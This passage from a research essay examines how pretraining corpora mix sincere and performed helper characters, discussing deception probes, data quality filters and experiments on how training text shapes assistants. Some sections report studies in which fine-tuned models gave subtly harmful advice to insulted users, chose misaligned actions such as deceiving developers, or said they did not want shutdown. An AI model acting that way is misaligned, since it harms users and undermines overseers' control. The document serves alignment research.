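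Research on deception probes shows why testing probes on ordinary stories isn't enough. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had language models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. It measured each probe's AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94.

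However, the true answers always came after the assistant's instructions and the false ones after a character's, so a probe could score well by detecting which instructions were present. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the character's instructions, one probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44.

Some probes had apparently learned to detect obedience. In one test, the model had to give the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer came in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.5, and the exception had performed badly on the original test. The researchers then trained a new probe with added examples in which the instructions required a false answer. It scored 0.98 even when both answers followed the character's instructions.

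A sincerity direction could fail in the same way. If the sincere helpers in the training stories are usually warmer than the performing ones, a direction that measures only warmth will do well on similar stories, but its AUROC will fall toward 0 on stories about gruff but sincere friends and charming but insincere salesmen. The training stories should include some of these reversed cases, and others should be held back for testing.

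A direction could pass every test in the table and still not measure sincerity, because researchers can't list every possible confusion in advance. On Gemma 4 31B, one deception probe scored almost perfectly on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' tests for known confusions, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's instructions. The final test should use real text whose writer's motive is known independently, such as the letters from fraud convictions proposed for testing intent classifiers.

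### Why steering is not enough

A vector that steers a model well may still be poor at classifying text. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, studied the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive without telling it to. A probe on the last token before the model's response was right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. But steering with a vector from that position raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 45.9 out of 100. Probes on the response itself were right 93% of the time.

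Steering also can't show which of several directions is the right one. Moskvoretskii and colleagues computed three vectors for evil, from descriptions, dialogue and stories. Steering with any of them made the model more evil, but the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5. If activations varied equally in all directions, scores from two such vectors would correlate below 0.5, so switching vectors would often change which passages count as showing the trait. Researchers should choose a direction for sincerity by how accurately it labels new stories, and use steering only as a supporting test.

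They should also include stories in which readers have to infer that the helper is performing. Luikham found that probes trained on deception the model had been told to commit detected only 16% of its spontaneous fabrications and 39% of its misleading omissions. Using only stories that state outright that the helper is performing may cause a similar problem, since the resulting direction could miss characters whose performance is only implied.

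A single direction may not cover every kind of performer. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) reports that matching probes to specific types of deception could improve the AUROC by 0.108, compared with 0.032 for the best single probe. The choice of contrasting instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. Separate directions for sales, approval and deception would therefore be worth testing. Several teams should also write their own sets of stories. If the estimated share of sincere helpers changes greatly between sets, it reflects the stories more than the corpus.

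## How quality filters change the mix

Developers discard most of the text they crawl before a model learns from it. FineWeb contained 15 trillion tokens at release, and a filter for educational pages kept only 1.3 trillion. If filters remove performing characters more often than sincere ones, a model learns from a higher share of sincere characters than the web contains. Nobody appears to have measured this directly, but several studies show which kinds of pages filters keep.

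### The retention calculation

Suppose 30% of the helper passages in a crawl are performed and the rest are sincere. A filter keeps 10% of the performed passages and 20% of the sincere ones. Out of 1,000 passages, it keeps 30 of the 300 performed ones and 140 of the 700 sincere ones. The performed share falls to 30 ÷ 170, or about 18%.

The calculation is simpler with odds:

odds after = odds before × (share of performed passages kept ÷ share of sincere passages kept)

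Here the odds of performed to sincere passages go from 3:7 to 3:14. A much stricter filter that kept 1% of the performed passages and 2% of the sincere ones would also leave a mix that is 18% performed, because only the ratio of the two retention rates affects the mix.

| How often the filter keeps performed passages, compared with sincere ones | Performed share after filtering, starting from 30% |
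|---|---|
| A quarter as often | 10% |
| Half as often | 18% |
| Equally often | 30% |
| Twice as often | 46% |

If a developer applies several filters in turn, their ratios multiply, as long as each ratio describes the text that the previous filter left.

Researchers could estimate the ratio with little extra work by running a public filter on documents in which coders have already labelled the helpers for a corpus audit. With the 1,000 passages above, sampling error would leave a range of about 13% to 24% for the performed share after filtering. They would need to run the filter on whole documents, because it keeps or removes all the helpers on a page together.

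### Word lists and other rules

C4, an older web corpus, excludes every document containing a word from a public list of obscene words, originally compiled to keep them out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into 50 clusters by their vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics. The list includes the word "sex", so the filter could easily have removed a nurse's answer to a question about contraception.

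Dodge and colleagues estimate that the list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English.

The word list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, so the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the others. A long text has more chances to contain a listed word. The list therefore probably removed many long stories and forum threads, including the helpful characters in them, while a short sales page for a mattress would have passed.

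Dodge and colleagues recommended against using such lists, and some later developers checked web addresses instead. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes a filter meant to remove fraudulent and adult sites. It blocks 4.6 million domains and scores the words in each address. The paper also reports that commonly used lists of domains wrongly included popular blogging platforms. FineWeb also filters by address. Address filters may remove a fraudster's own website, but they can't remove a con artist's posts on an ordinary forum.

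Other rules depend on the form of the text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes three that together removed about 22% of the tokens. They remove a document if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 10% of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Many product listings would fail these tests, and so might a chat in which a volunteer types lines like "did you try the reset button", which has 28 characters and no full stop.

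Removing duplicates can have the opposite effect on advertising. The FineWeb paper reports that when duplicates were removed across all crawls together, only 10% of one crawl from 2013 survived, and it contained more advertisements than the 90% that was removed. Useful pages are probably more likely to have duplicates because they stay online for years and appear in many crawls. The final dataset removes duplicates within each crawl separately.

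In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose writing ten older filters removed. They collected 10.3 million websites with a page describing the site's creator, then tested the filters on another page from each site. One filter, a set of rules developed for DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages. That difference would raise the ratio of individuals' pages to organisations' pages by only about 3%.

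Differences between occupations and topics were much larger. The Gopher rules removed 40% of pages from a group of sites dominated by online stores, but only 16% of pages by counsellors and 17% by psychotherapists. One rule requires common words such as "the", "of" and "with", which a list of product specifications might not contain.

Some of the other filters scored pages by how closely they resembled a reference collection. When Lucy and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, a filter modelled on GPT-3's removed 24% of pages by self-described realtors. A filter trained to prefer Wikipedia removed 20% of pages by dental assistants and 20% by women who called themselves "momma". These filters evidently penalised some people who sell for a living and some who probably care for others.

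The study appeared a few months before the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters, so it covers neither. FineWeb still uses a version of the Gopher rules.

### FineWeb-Edu's educational score

FineWeb-Edu is the educational part of FineWeb. Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. A much smaller model was then trained to predict these scores, and FineWeb-Edu consists of the pages with a predicted score of at least 3.

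The instructions tell Llama to score a page by adding up points. A page earns the first point for basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. The third point requires a coherent page that introduces key ideas from a school curriculum, and the fifth requires outstanding teaching material with no irrelevant content. None of the criteria concerns the writer's motive. A drug company's clear explanation of how lungs work might therefore score 3 despite an advertisement for its inhaler. A friend's devoted advice about getting through a divorce would probably score lower, because it teaches no school subject.

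Like the CORE-based genre classifier, the smaller model can read only 512 tokens at a time and may miss a closing sales pitch.

### DCLM's resemblance to helpful answers

*DataComp-LM* (2024) presents the DCLM filter, which keeps the 10% of web documents that most resemble examples of helpful writing. The filter is a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words, trained on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages. The other half were the examples of helpful writing, which came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of synthetic instructions and responses, and from popular posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where volunteers explain things in simple terms. Wettig and colleagues describe these examples as mostly conversations with GPT-4.

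A low-scoring page isn't necessarily bad. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) points out that the random pages, which the classifier treats as low-quality, include a lot of well-formed text.

The reference text probably contains far more helpers than ordinary web text, but little in it would train the classifier to favor sincere ones. GPT-4's polite answers rarely contain evidence of a motive. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, DCLM's creators chose the Reddit answers by reader score. A volunteer who wants admiration can earn those votes as easily as one who cares whether the reader understands.

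DCLM uses this reference text because it produced the best models. In one comparison, a model trained on the selected pages scored 41.0 on a collection of benchmarks, while using Wikipedia as the reference gave 35.7. Myntti and colleagues found that training on persuasive text gives poor results on similar benchmarks, so developers who choose filters by benchmark score will tend to remove advertising even if they never think about motive.

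The choice of benchmark can also affect how many volunteers remain in the data. Wettig and colleagues searched for the mix of formats that would most improve a model's performance on particular tests. Comment sections and forums made up 8.7% of the mix for MMLU, a test of knowledge and problem solving, but only 4.8% for HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

### What the two filters keep

Wettig and colleagues applied both filters to their 200-billion-token corpus, each time selecting the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens. The percentages below are shares of tokens, using their format labels:

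| Format | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge article | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Tutorial | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Question-and-answer forum | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Comment section or discussion forum | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Frequently asked questions | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
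| Customer support | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Spam or advertisements | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu filters both increase the shares of tutorials, knowledge articles, academic writing and question-and-answer forums, and greatly reduce the share of product pages. They differ most on comment sections and creative writing, which DCLM increases and FineWeb-Edu reduces.

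Each filter kept about 15% of the tokens overall, so we can convert these shares into retention rates. DCLM kept 15% × 12.4 ÷ 8.3, or about 22%, of the text in comment sections and forums. The next table applies such rates to 1,000 invented helper passages:

| Source | Passages (invented) | Performed share (invented) | Kept by FineWeb-Edu | Kept by DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment sections and forums | 500 | 10% | 8.0% | 22.4% |
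| Tutorials | 200 | 30% | 27.9% | 21.3% |
| Product pages | 300 | 90% | 5.3% | 3.7% |

Before filtering, 38% of the helpers are performing. The share falls to about 31% with FineWeb-Edu and 20% with DCLM. FineWeb-Edu has the smaller effect because it removes most of the forum volunteers along with the advertisers.

This calculation assumes that, within each format, a filter keeps sincere helpers and performers equally often. If DCLM instead kept performers twice as often in every format, the share would be about 30%. That could happen if salespeople write polished answers that sound like GPT-4 while volunteers write short, untidy ones.

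Wettig and colleagues tested how much of each filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of topics and formats. They copied each filter's proportions but chose pages at random within each combination of topic and format. FineWeb-Edu raised a small model's average score on nine benchmarks from 51.6% to 54.2%, and copying its proportions gave 53.8%, which is 84% of the gain. DCLM raised the score to 55.1%, but copying its proportions gave only 52.8%, or 35% of the gain. DCLM's benefit therefore depends more on which pages it chooses within each topic and format.

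The 84% figure applies to benchmark scores, so it doesn't mean that FineWeb-Edu chooses pages almost at random within a format. The study also measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. On ordinary web text, the model trained on unfiltered data had a perplexity of 12.1. Matching FineWeb-Edu's proportions of topics and formats raised it to 12.9, while using the filter itself raised it to 14.7. The choice of individual pages evidently changes the training text much more than the mix of topics and formats does. An audit of the filter's effect on helpful characters would therefore need to code passages within each format before and after filtering.

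### Advertising in the highest tier

Some advertising passes even strict filters. The developers of Nemotron-CC combined several classifiers to sort its pages into five quality tiers. Idahl and colleagues took 10,000 documents from each tier and labelled them with their propella-1 models. Higher tiers had better writing and denser information on average, but the highest tier still contained pages whose commercial bias was "heavy" or "pure marketing", and some with little information or missing text.

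The researchers show only in a chart how common these pages are. Sampling error should be small, since a share of 5% in 10,000 documents would be accurate to within about half a percentage point. Errors in the models' labels could matter more.

A count of heavily commercial pages would also miss skilled performers such as Ruth, whose clear, balanced hearing-aid guide might earn a high quality score.

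### Likely effects on each kind of helper

The format shares are measurements of pages, but the effects on helpers are still inferences.

Filtering probably makes advertisers much less common. Before filtering, product pages and spam make up about as much text as comment sections, tutorials, question-and-answer forums, customer support and FAQs combined. After filtering with FineWeb-Edu, those other formats together have nearly three times as much text as product pages and spam, and after filtering with DCLM they have about five times as much.

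The performers who survive filtering are probably more skilled. The earlier example had 700 sincere helpers, 150 clumsy performers and 150 skilled ones. If a filter keeps 5% of the clumsy performers and 20% of everyone else, the share of performers falls from 30% to 21%, but 80% of the remaining performers are skilled. The intent classifier in that example detects half the performers before filtering and only 26% afterwards. Auditors who reuse its original error rate will undercount performers in the filtered corpus.

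Whether filtering raises or lowers the share of forum volunteers depends on the filter and on what the volunteers write about. FineWeb-Edu cuts comment sections and forums roughly in half, and the share of text about social life falls from 4.8% to 1.3%. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that a model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a perplexity of 29.9 (lower is better) on a sample of Reddit text, compared with 23.8 for one trained on FineWeb. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the FineWeb-Edu model was slightly better. FineWeb-Edu probably keeps a volunteer who explains photosynthesis more often than one who comforts a stranger after a breakup. DCLM leaves the share of text about social life almost unchanged, at 4.4%, and probably keeps more of both kinds of volunteer.

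Fictional helpers probably become rarer with FineWeb-Edu and more common with DCLM. FineWeb-Edu reduces creative writing but raises the share of text about literature from 4.9% to 5.9%, so it may keep more lessons about novels and fewer novels. Narrators often reveal a character's motive, so FineWeb-Edu could remove some of the clearest evidence of whether a helper is sincere or performing. The effect on the share of helpers who are sincere is uncertain because nobody has measured how many fictional helpers are performing.

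The DCLM filter should be especially likely to keep text that sounds like an AI assistant. Most helpers in that text are probably undetermined, so filtering could reduce the number of obvious salespeople without increasing the share of helpers who show evidence of concern. If the crawl already contains chatbot output, the filter will probably select for that too.

### When a machine rewrites the text

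Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them, often in the style of an encyclopedia. This can change which pages pass a quality filter. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in this style, telling it to preserve the information. They scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones.

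After rewriting, the average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and it rose in all 26 subject areas tested. Depending on the classifier, about 5% to 7% of pages passed the threshold of 3 only after rewriting. That is a large change for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of the tokens. A sales page could therefore pass because its style had improved, even if its purpose was still to sell.

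The original scores may also be too high. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to score 100 pages using the FineWeb-Edu instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a Llama model's. The researchers had chosen pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages.

Neither experiment examined motive, but rewriting can easily remove the evidence of it. Suppose a volunteer writes, "I sat up all night with the same leak, so message me if it starts again. Turn the valve a quarter turn." An encyclopedia-style version might read only, "A quarter turn of the valve usually stops the leak." This keeps the advice but removes the offer to help again and any identifiable helper. A rewritten sales page might likewise keep the recommendation but lose the sentence "I earn a commission on every order."

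Rewriting can therefore make a corpus look more sincere without changing anyone's motive. Suppose it removes the evidence for 20 of the sincere helpers and 8 of the performers in the earlier sample of 40 sincere, 10 performed and 50 undetermined helpers. That leaves 20 sincere, 2 performed and 78 undetermined. Among helpers with evidence, the sincere share rises from 80% to 91%, but the possible range for the sincere share of the whole sample widens from 40–90% to 20–98%.

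Researchers could measure this effect by having coders label the same passages before and after rewriting, without telling them which version they are reading. They should also count the passages in which the helper disappears, because comparing only the remaining helpers would miss them. If a developer trains on both versions, the training data still includes the evidence of motive in the original, so an audit should code both and record how often each appears in training.

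## Whether the proportion in the text predicts the assistant's character

Even if an audit found that exactly 30% of the helpers in a filtered corpus were performing, a developer wouldn't know whether the Assistant would behave like them or like the other 70%. Post-training might favour one kind of helper, and some characters might influence the model more than others. Nobody appears to have varied the share of performing helpers in training text and then examined the Assistant, but several experiments have varied something similar.

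### A hundred stories out of six thousand

*Story Imprinting* tests whether an assistant picks up the behaviour of human characters. The researchers had a language model write short stories in which one person asks another for everyday advice, such as how to plan a trip. In most stories, both people stay polite and the advice is good. In the sabotage stories, the person asking for help suddenly insults the helper, who stays outwardly calm but begins to give subtly harmful advice.

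The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on three sets of 6,000 stories, containing 0, 100 or 2,000 sabotage stories. Another model then played users with 12 problems, from insulin doses to mortgage payments, that appeared in none of the stories. After training on 100 sabotage stories (1.7% of the set), the assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Without any sabotage stories in training, the rate with rude users was 0.9%.

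Some of that 16% may not be sabotage. An assistant that warns against bypassing a circuit breaker, then gives in to an angry user, also ends up giving harmful advice. The researchers therefore wrote a stricter test in which the insult has nothing to do with the advice. In one scenario, the user mentions a serious reaction to the painkiller naproxen, later insults the assistant's writing, and asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen. Ibuprofen could cause the same reaction.

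In this test, GPT-4.1 almost never recommended the dangerous option after training on 100 sabotage stories. After 2,000, it did so 8.4% to 64.4% of the time, depending on the scenario. Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, gave dangerous recommendations 3.2% to 21.5% of the time after 100 sabotage stories, but it also gave them 12.6% of the time in the painkiller scenario without training on any. The evidence that 2,000 stories can teach sabotage is therefore much stronger than the evidence that 100 can.

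The 1.7% figure also makes the result look more surprising than it is. The polite stories contain no insults, so every insulted helper in the training set responds with sabotage. A corpus could be 98% sincere overall and still contain only bad examples of how helpers treat people who insult them. An audit should record the situation as well as the motive, because the overall share may predict poorly what an assistant will do in situations that are rare in the corpus.

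The number of examples matters too. In the conversations with rude users, Kimi-K2.6 gave harmful advice 18.6% of the time after 100 sabotage stories and 59.9% after 2,000, even though all the insulted helpers in both sets behaved the same way.

### Feelings that appear only in the narration

Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* comes closer to the problem of undetermined helpers. The helpers in its stories give competent advice about spreadsheets or comfort someone in distress, but never say which they prefer. Only the narration hints at their preference, for example by describing fingers that hesitate over the keyboard. Two LLM judges checked the stories, and the researchers discarded any that stated a preference outright.

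They then asked Kimi-K2.6 to choose between a spreadsheet task and an emotional support task. It chose the spreadsheet 66% of the time after training on stories about helpers who seemed to enjoy spreadsheets, 43% after neutral stories and 16% after stories about helpers who seemed to dislike them. The effect spread to tasks that weren't in the stories. For example, the model trained on stories about helpers who seemed to enjoy spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting books or films 61% of the time, compared with 32% for the model trained on stories about helpers who seemed to dislike them.

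A classifier that scored only the dialogue would probably have treated all these helpers alike, yet they produced different assistants. If a narrator mentions that a courteous adviser is thinking about her commission, a model may learn from that too. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because someone can dislike spreadsheets and still care about the person who needs one. It also measured which tasks the assistant said it preferred, but didn't test whether its help with the others was worse.

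### Weighting characters by resemblance

To find out which characters influence the Assistant most, the researchers gave two kinds of character different odd habits. When someone told them not to do something, helpful characters began talking about bees and dismissive characters about crows. The training set contained 4,000 stories about each kind, and the researchers repeated the experiment with the animals swapped, in case one habit was easier to learn.

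Afterwards, when a user told the assistant not to do something, it showed the helpful character's habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. The gap was smaller when a polite person asking for help replaced the dismissive character (about 30% for the helper's habit and 20% for the asker's). A system prompt that made the assistant dismissive reversed the preference, so the model had learned both habits and used the one that suited its current persona.

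One rival was a saboteur, a kind of performed helper who seemed helpful but gave subtly harmful advice. The assistant copied the truly helpful character more often than it copied the saboteur. In a smaller experiment without a helpful character, it generally copied the saboteur more than the dismissive character. A performer who gave good advice would presumably resemble the Assistant even more closely than the saboteur did.

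These results are a good reason to weight helpers by how much they resemble the Assistant:

weighted performed share = total weight of performed helpers ÷ total weight of all helpers

Suppose a text has 1,000 helpers, each in a separate passage, and 300 of them are performing while 700 are sincere. Of the performers, 250 are polite advisers who resemble the Assistant, while only 200 of the sincere helpers resemble it. If each Assistant-like helper counts five times as much as any other, the performers' total weight is 1,300 and the sincere helpers' is 1,500, so the performers' weighted share is 46% rather than 30%. If an Assistant-like helper counts only one and a half times as much, the share is 35%.

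Those two weights match the ratios in the bee and crow experiments (50 to 10 and 30 to 20), but they came from stories with artificial habits and may not apply to ordinary text. Resemblance is also hard to judge by eye, because it can depend on details a coder would probably not think to record, such as the university on a helper's mug or sweatshirt. In another experiment, the researchers changed only that detail in the same set of stories. The assistant adopted the habits of helpers from elite universities 49.6% of the time and those of other helpers 21.7%.

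Researchers could instead use a model's activations to measure how similar each character is to the assistant. Before using those scores as weights, they should check that the scores predict which habits the assistant adopts.

### Why this may conflict with the persona selection model

According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, post-training makes the Assistant more knowledgeable and helpful, "roughly within the space of existing personas". A character that talks about bees whenever someone says "don't" doesn't clearly match any existing persona. The stories are also about humans and written in the third person, so they aren't direct evidence about the Assistant's character. For these reasons, the researchers think their results complicate the theory.

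The researchers suggest that the model matches internal states instead. When a user insults the assistant, the model's state resembles its state at the same point in a story about a helpful person, and it continues in a similar way. This explanation fits the effect of resemblance well, but it doesn't yet predict the effect's strength because the researchers don't specify how to calculate the similarity.

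The two accounts may be compatible. The stories could have changed how the model predicts helpful people in general will behave, and the change would then apply to the Assistant because it is one of them. If so, the proportion of sincere helpers among characters like the Assistant would matter more than the proportion across the whole corpus.

We also don't know how strong these effects would be in ordinary pretraining. The researchers found the same preference for similar characters in a base model that they trained directly on the stories, but the effect was substantially weaker when they mixed the stories with other text to resemble a pretraining corpus.

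### Adding text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* is the closest published study to an experiment on proportions in pretraining text. It trained four main versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens each. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents about AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total and showed bad behavior in one version's documents and good behavior in the other's.

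The researchers then gave all four the same post-training, with 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The test questions described a high-stakes situation and offered one aligned action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving the developers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action:

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After post-training |
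|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 28% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 21% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 9% |

The text about well-behaved AI had a large effect that persisted after post-training. The effect also appeared on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, where the base model's rate fell from 40% to 6%.

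The text about badly behaved AI made the base model slightly worse but the finished assistant considerably better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model that has seen more bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, which would make it easier to remove in post-training. If the same is true of characters who only perform helpfulness, a corpus with more of them might produce an assistant whose helpfulness is more sincere.

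When a text appears in training can reverse its effect. When the researchers added the text about badly behaved AI only in roughly the last tenth of training, or in a short extra stage at the end, the finished assistants chose the misaligned action 42% and 43% of the time. A single proportion for the whole corpus would not capture this effect of timing.

Stories about admirable AI characters reduced misalignment far less than short documents describing how an AI should act in specific high-stakes situations. The researchers point out that stories use many of their tokens on plot and scenery, and that the situations in them were less like the test questions. A devoted nurse in a long novel might therefore influence an assistant less than her share of the text suggests.

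The researchers trained each version only once, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning, which leading developers now use heavily. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on tests of traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. The results may not carry over to larger models or to a quality as subtle as sincerity.

*Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) shows that the content of post-training matters as well as its amount. A Llama model that had learned compassion for animals from 3,000 synthetic examples scored 60.2% on a test of that compassion. It scored 35.7% after fine-tuning on general helpfulness data, but 65.2% after the same amount of fine-tuning on coding data. These scores come from only 30 English questions, though the gap also appeared on questions in other languages. A count of the compassionate characters in the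 earlier text would have been the same for both fine-tuned models.

### Text that differs only in motive

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) kept the tasks in their training text the same and varied only why people were doing them. They wrote four sets of documents about people using AI assistants, based on 1,625 situations from public reports. In one set, for example, researchers use AI literature reviews to make findings accessible to the public, and in another they use the reviews to mislead funders. In the other two, users pursue legitimate personal goals or simply want to finish the task.

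They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-32B on each set. The copy trained on text about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while each of the others did so for at most 2%.

The difference also affected how the models treated people in a game. A model starts with $10 and decides how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may return some of it. The model trained on exploitative users withheld money mainly from people. When the other player had a record of ten exploitative exchanges, it sent a person $0.08 on average, compared with $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided how much to return.

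The most direct evidence on whether a proportion predicts behaviour comes from tests that vary the proportion. Kumar and colleagues mixed the documents about exploitative users with web text at 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% or 100% of the fine-tuning tokens. At 1%, the model endorsed the claim that users are mostly exploitative 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after web text alone. But increasing the share a hundredfold, from 1% to 100%, lowered the amount the model sent to a stranger only from $4.38 to $3.51.

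This is good evidence that a model can learn from a motive described in text even when the task stays the same. However, the motives described are those of users, and the results might differ for helpers. When the researchers trained the same model on the text about badly behaved AI from *Alignment Pretraining*, it endorsed the claim about exploitative users only 7.8% of the time, so whom the text describes evidently matters.

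The documents also present the motives as established findings about users in general. An audit that counts only individual helpers would miss this kind of text. An article claiming that most call-centre workers fake their concern contains no helper passage, but it might affect a model's expectations more than dozens of call transcripts would.

### Could the theory have explained either result?

A critic commenting on Marks and colleagues' theory argued that it could have explained either result of the insecure-code experiment, its main evidence. In that experiment, the model became more malicious in general. If it had stayed harmless, the critic said, supporters could have answered that most insecure code comes from well-meaning programmers who don't know any better. The critic therefore wanted predictions made in advance.

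Marks replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, because they contain flaws for no apparent reason. Marks estimated that about a sixth of the examples insert an unrequested command that lets every user of the computer read and change a file. The critic answered that careless programmers do this too and vastly outnumber malicious ones.

Marks also argued that base rates don't affect the direction of the prediction. The theory predicts that training will make the model more malicious, even if malice remains rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 programmers are malicious, and half of them would write a particular piece of flawed code, as would 5% of the well-meaning ones. The code would then come from 50 malicious programmers and 495 well-meaning ones, so seeing it raises the chance that a programmer is malicious from 1% to about 9%. Marks could cite this ninefold increase,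 while the critic could reply that about 91% of the programmers who write the code are well-meaning.

Marks's argument holds for the direction of the effect, but the critic is right that the theory doesn't predict its size.

Measuring the proportion before training would help to fix the size of the predicted effect, so that nobody could adjust the prediction after seeing the result. In the Bayesian version of the theory, if the starting odds for two models differ fourfold, they should still differ fourfold after identical post-training.

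The figures from *Alignment Pretraining* allow a rough version of this check. Before post-training, the odds of a misaligned choice were about eight times as high with ordinary text as with extra text about well-behaved AI. Afterwards they were about five times as high, which is fairly close. But with extra text about badly behaved AI, the odds were about 1.3 times those of the ordinary model before post-training and about half those of the ordinary model afterwards, so the simple Bayesian prediction gets the direction wrong. This doesn't decisively refute the prediction, because the study trained each model once and measured choices rather than the weights of different personas.

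### Weighting documents by their influence

Researchers can use influence functions to weight documents without deciding in advance which characters resemble the Assistant. These functions estimate how much more or less likely a particular output would become if a training document counted slightly more. Retraining the model once for every document could also measure this, but would take far too much compute.

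The calculation uses gradients, which are lists of numbers showing how a small change to each of the model's parameters would affect a probability:

influence ≈ **a** · H⁻¹**d**

Here **a** is the gradient for the log probability of the output, and **d** is the gradient for the log probability of the document. H describes how sharply the training error curves as the parameters change, and multiplying by its inverse converts **d** into the parameter change that extra weight on the document would cause. In a toy model with two parameters, suppose **a** is (2, 1) and H⁻¹**d** is (1, 1.5). The influence is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1.5 = 3.5, so the document makes the output more likely. A negative influence would mean the document makes the output less likely. Real models have billions of parameters, so researchers have to approximate H.

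*Story Imprinting* describes a 2023 study in which Grosse and colleagues applied this method to an assistant's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. One of the most influential documents, which a search for text about AI would have missed, was about a person struggling to survive in a desert.

To apply the method to helpers, researchers could choose answers that a sincere helper would give more often than a performer, such as admitting a mistake the user hasn't noticed. They could then estimate how much each passage in an audit sample influences those answers, and compare the totals for sincere and performed helpers. The result would depend on the chosen answers, so they should use many. It would also cover only small changes in the passages' weight, so it might not predict what happens if a developer removes half the performers from a corpus.

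### An experiment with planted proportions

A more decisive experiment would train matched models on corpora in which researchers had planted known proportions of sincere and performed helpers. Nobody appears to have done this. It would have five steps:

1. Write each helper passage in two versions with the same helpful words but different motives, as in the stories about Ana and Luke.
2. Add the same number of passages to several copies of a web corpus, making 10%, 50% or 90% of the added helpers performers.
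3. Train at least three models on each corpus, varying only the random starting point.
4. Check whether each measurement method detects the planted differences, without telling the people who apply it which corpus is which.
5. Give every model identical post-training and compare the assistants in new situations where sincere and performed helpers would act differently.

The web text already contains helper passages, which dilute the ones researchers plant. Suppose it has 4 million, 30% of them performed, and the researchers add 1 million. If 10% of the added passages are performed, the overall share is 26%, and if 90% are, it is 42%. The 16-point difference doesn't depend on the share in the original text, so researchers can test the methods without knowing that share.

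The methods should give different results:

| Method | Expected result as the planted share of performers rises |
|---|---|
| Genre classifier | No change, because the genres are the same |
| Intent classifier | Little change, unless the motives add sales language |
| Corpus audit | An increase that matches the planted difference |
| Characters sampled from the base model | More performers |
| Proposed sincerity direction | Lower average scores for sincerity |

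If a genre classifier detected a difference, the corpora would contain a mistake, such as sincere passages that sound more like blogs. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable persona vectors early in pretraining, so researchers could also apply the last two methods to checkpoints to see when the difference appears.

The post-training should come in two forms. One would use only questions that sincere and performing helpers would answer the same way, and the other would add examples that distinguish them. Comparing the two would show how much distinguishing evidence it takes to offset the proportion in the pretraining text. The final test could include cases where nobody will check the assistant's work, or where an honest answer will disappoint the user.

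Researchers should publish their predictions before post-training begins. With overall shares of 26% and 42%, the odds of a performer differ by a factor of about two, so the simple Bayesian theory predicts roughly twice the odds of performer-like behaviour in the second group of assistants. Other results would favour other explanations:

| Result after identical post-training | Likely explanation |
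|---|---|
| The odds differ by about the predicted factor | The proportion sets the starting odds |
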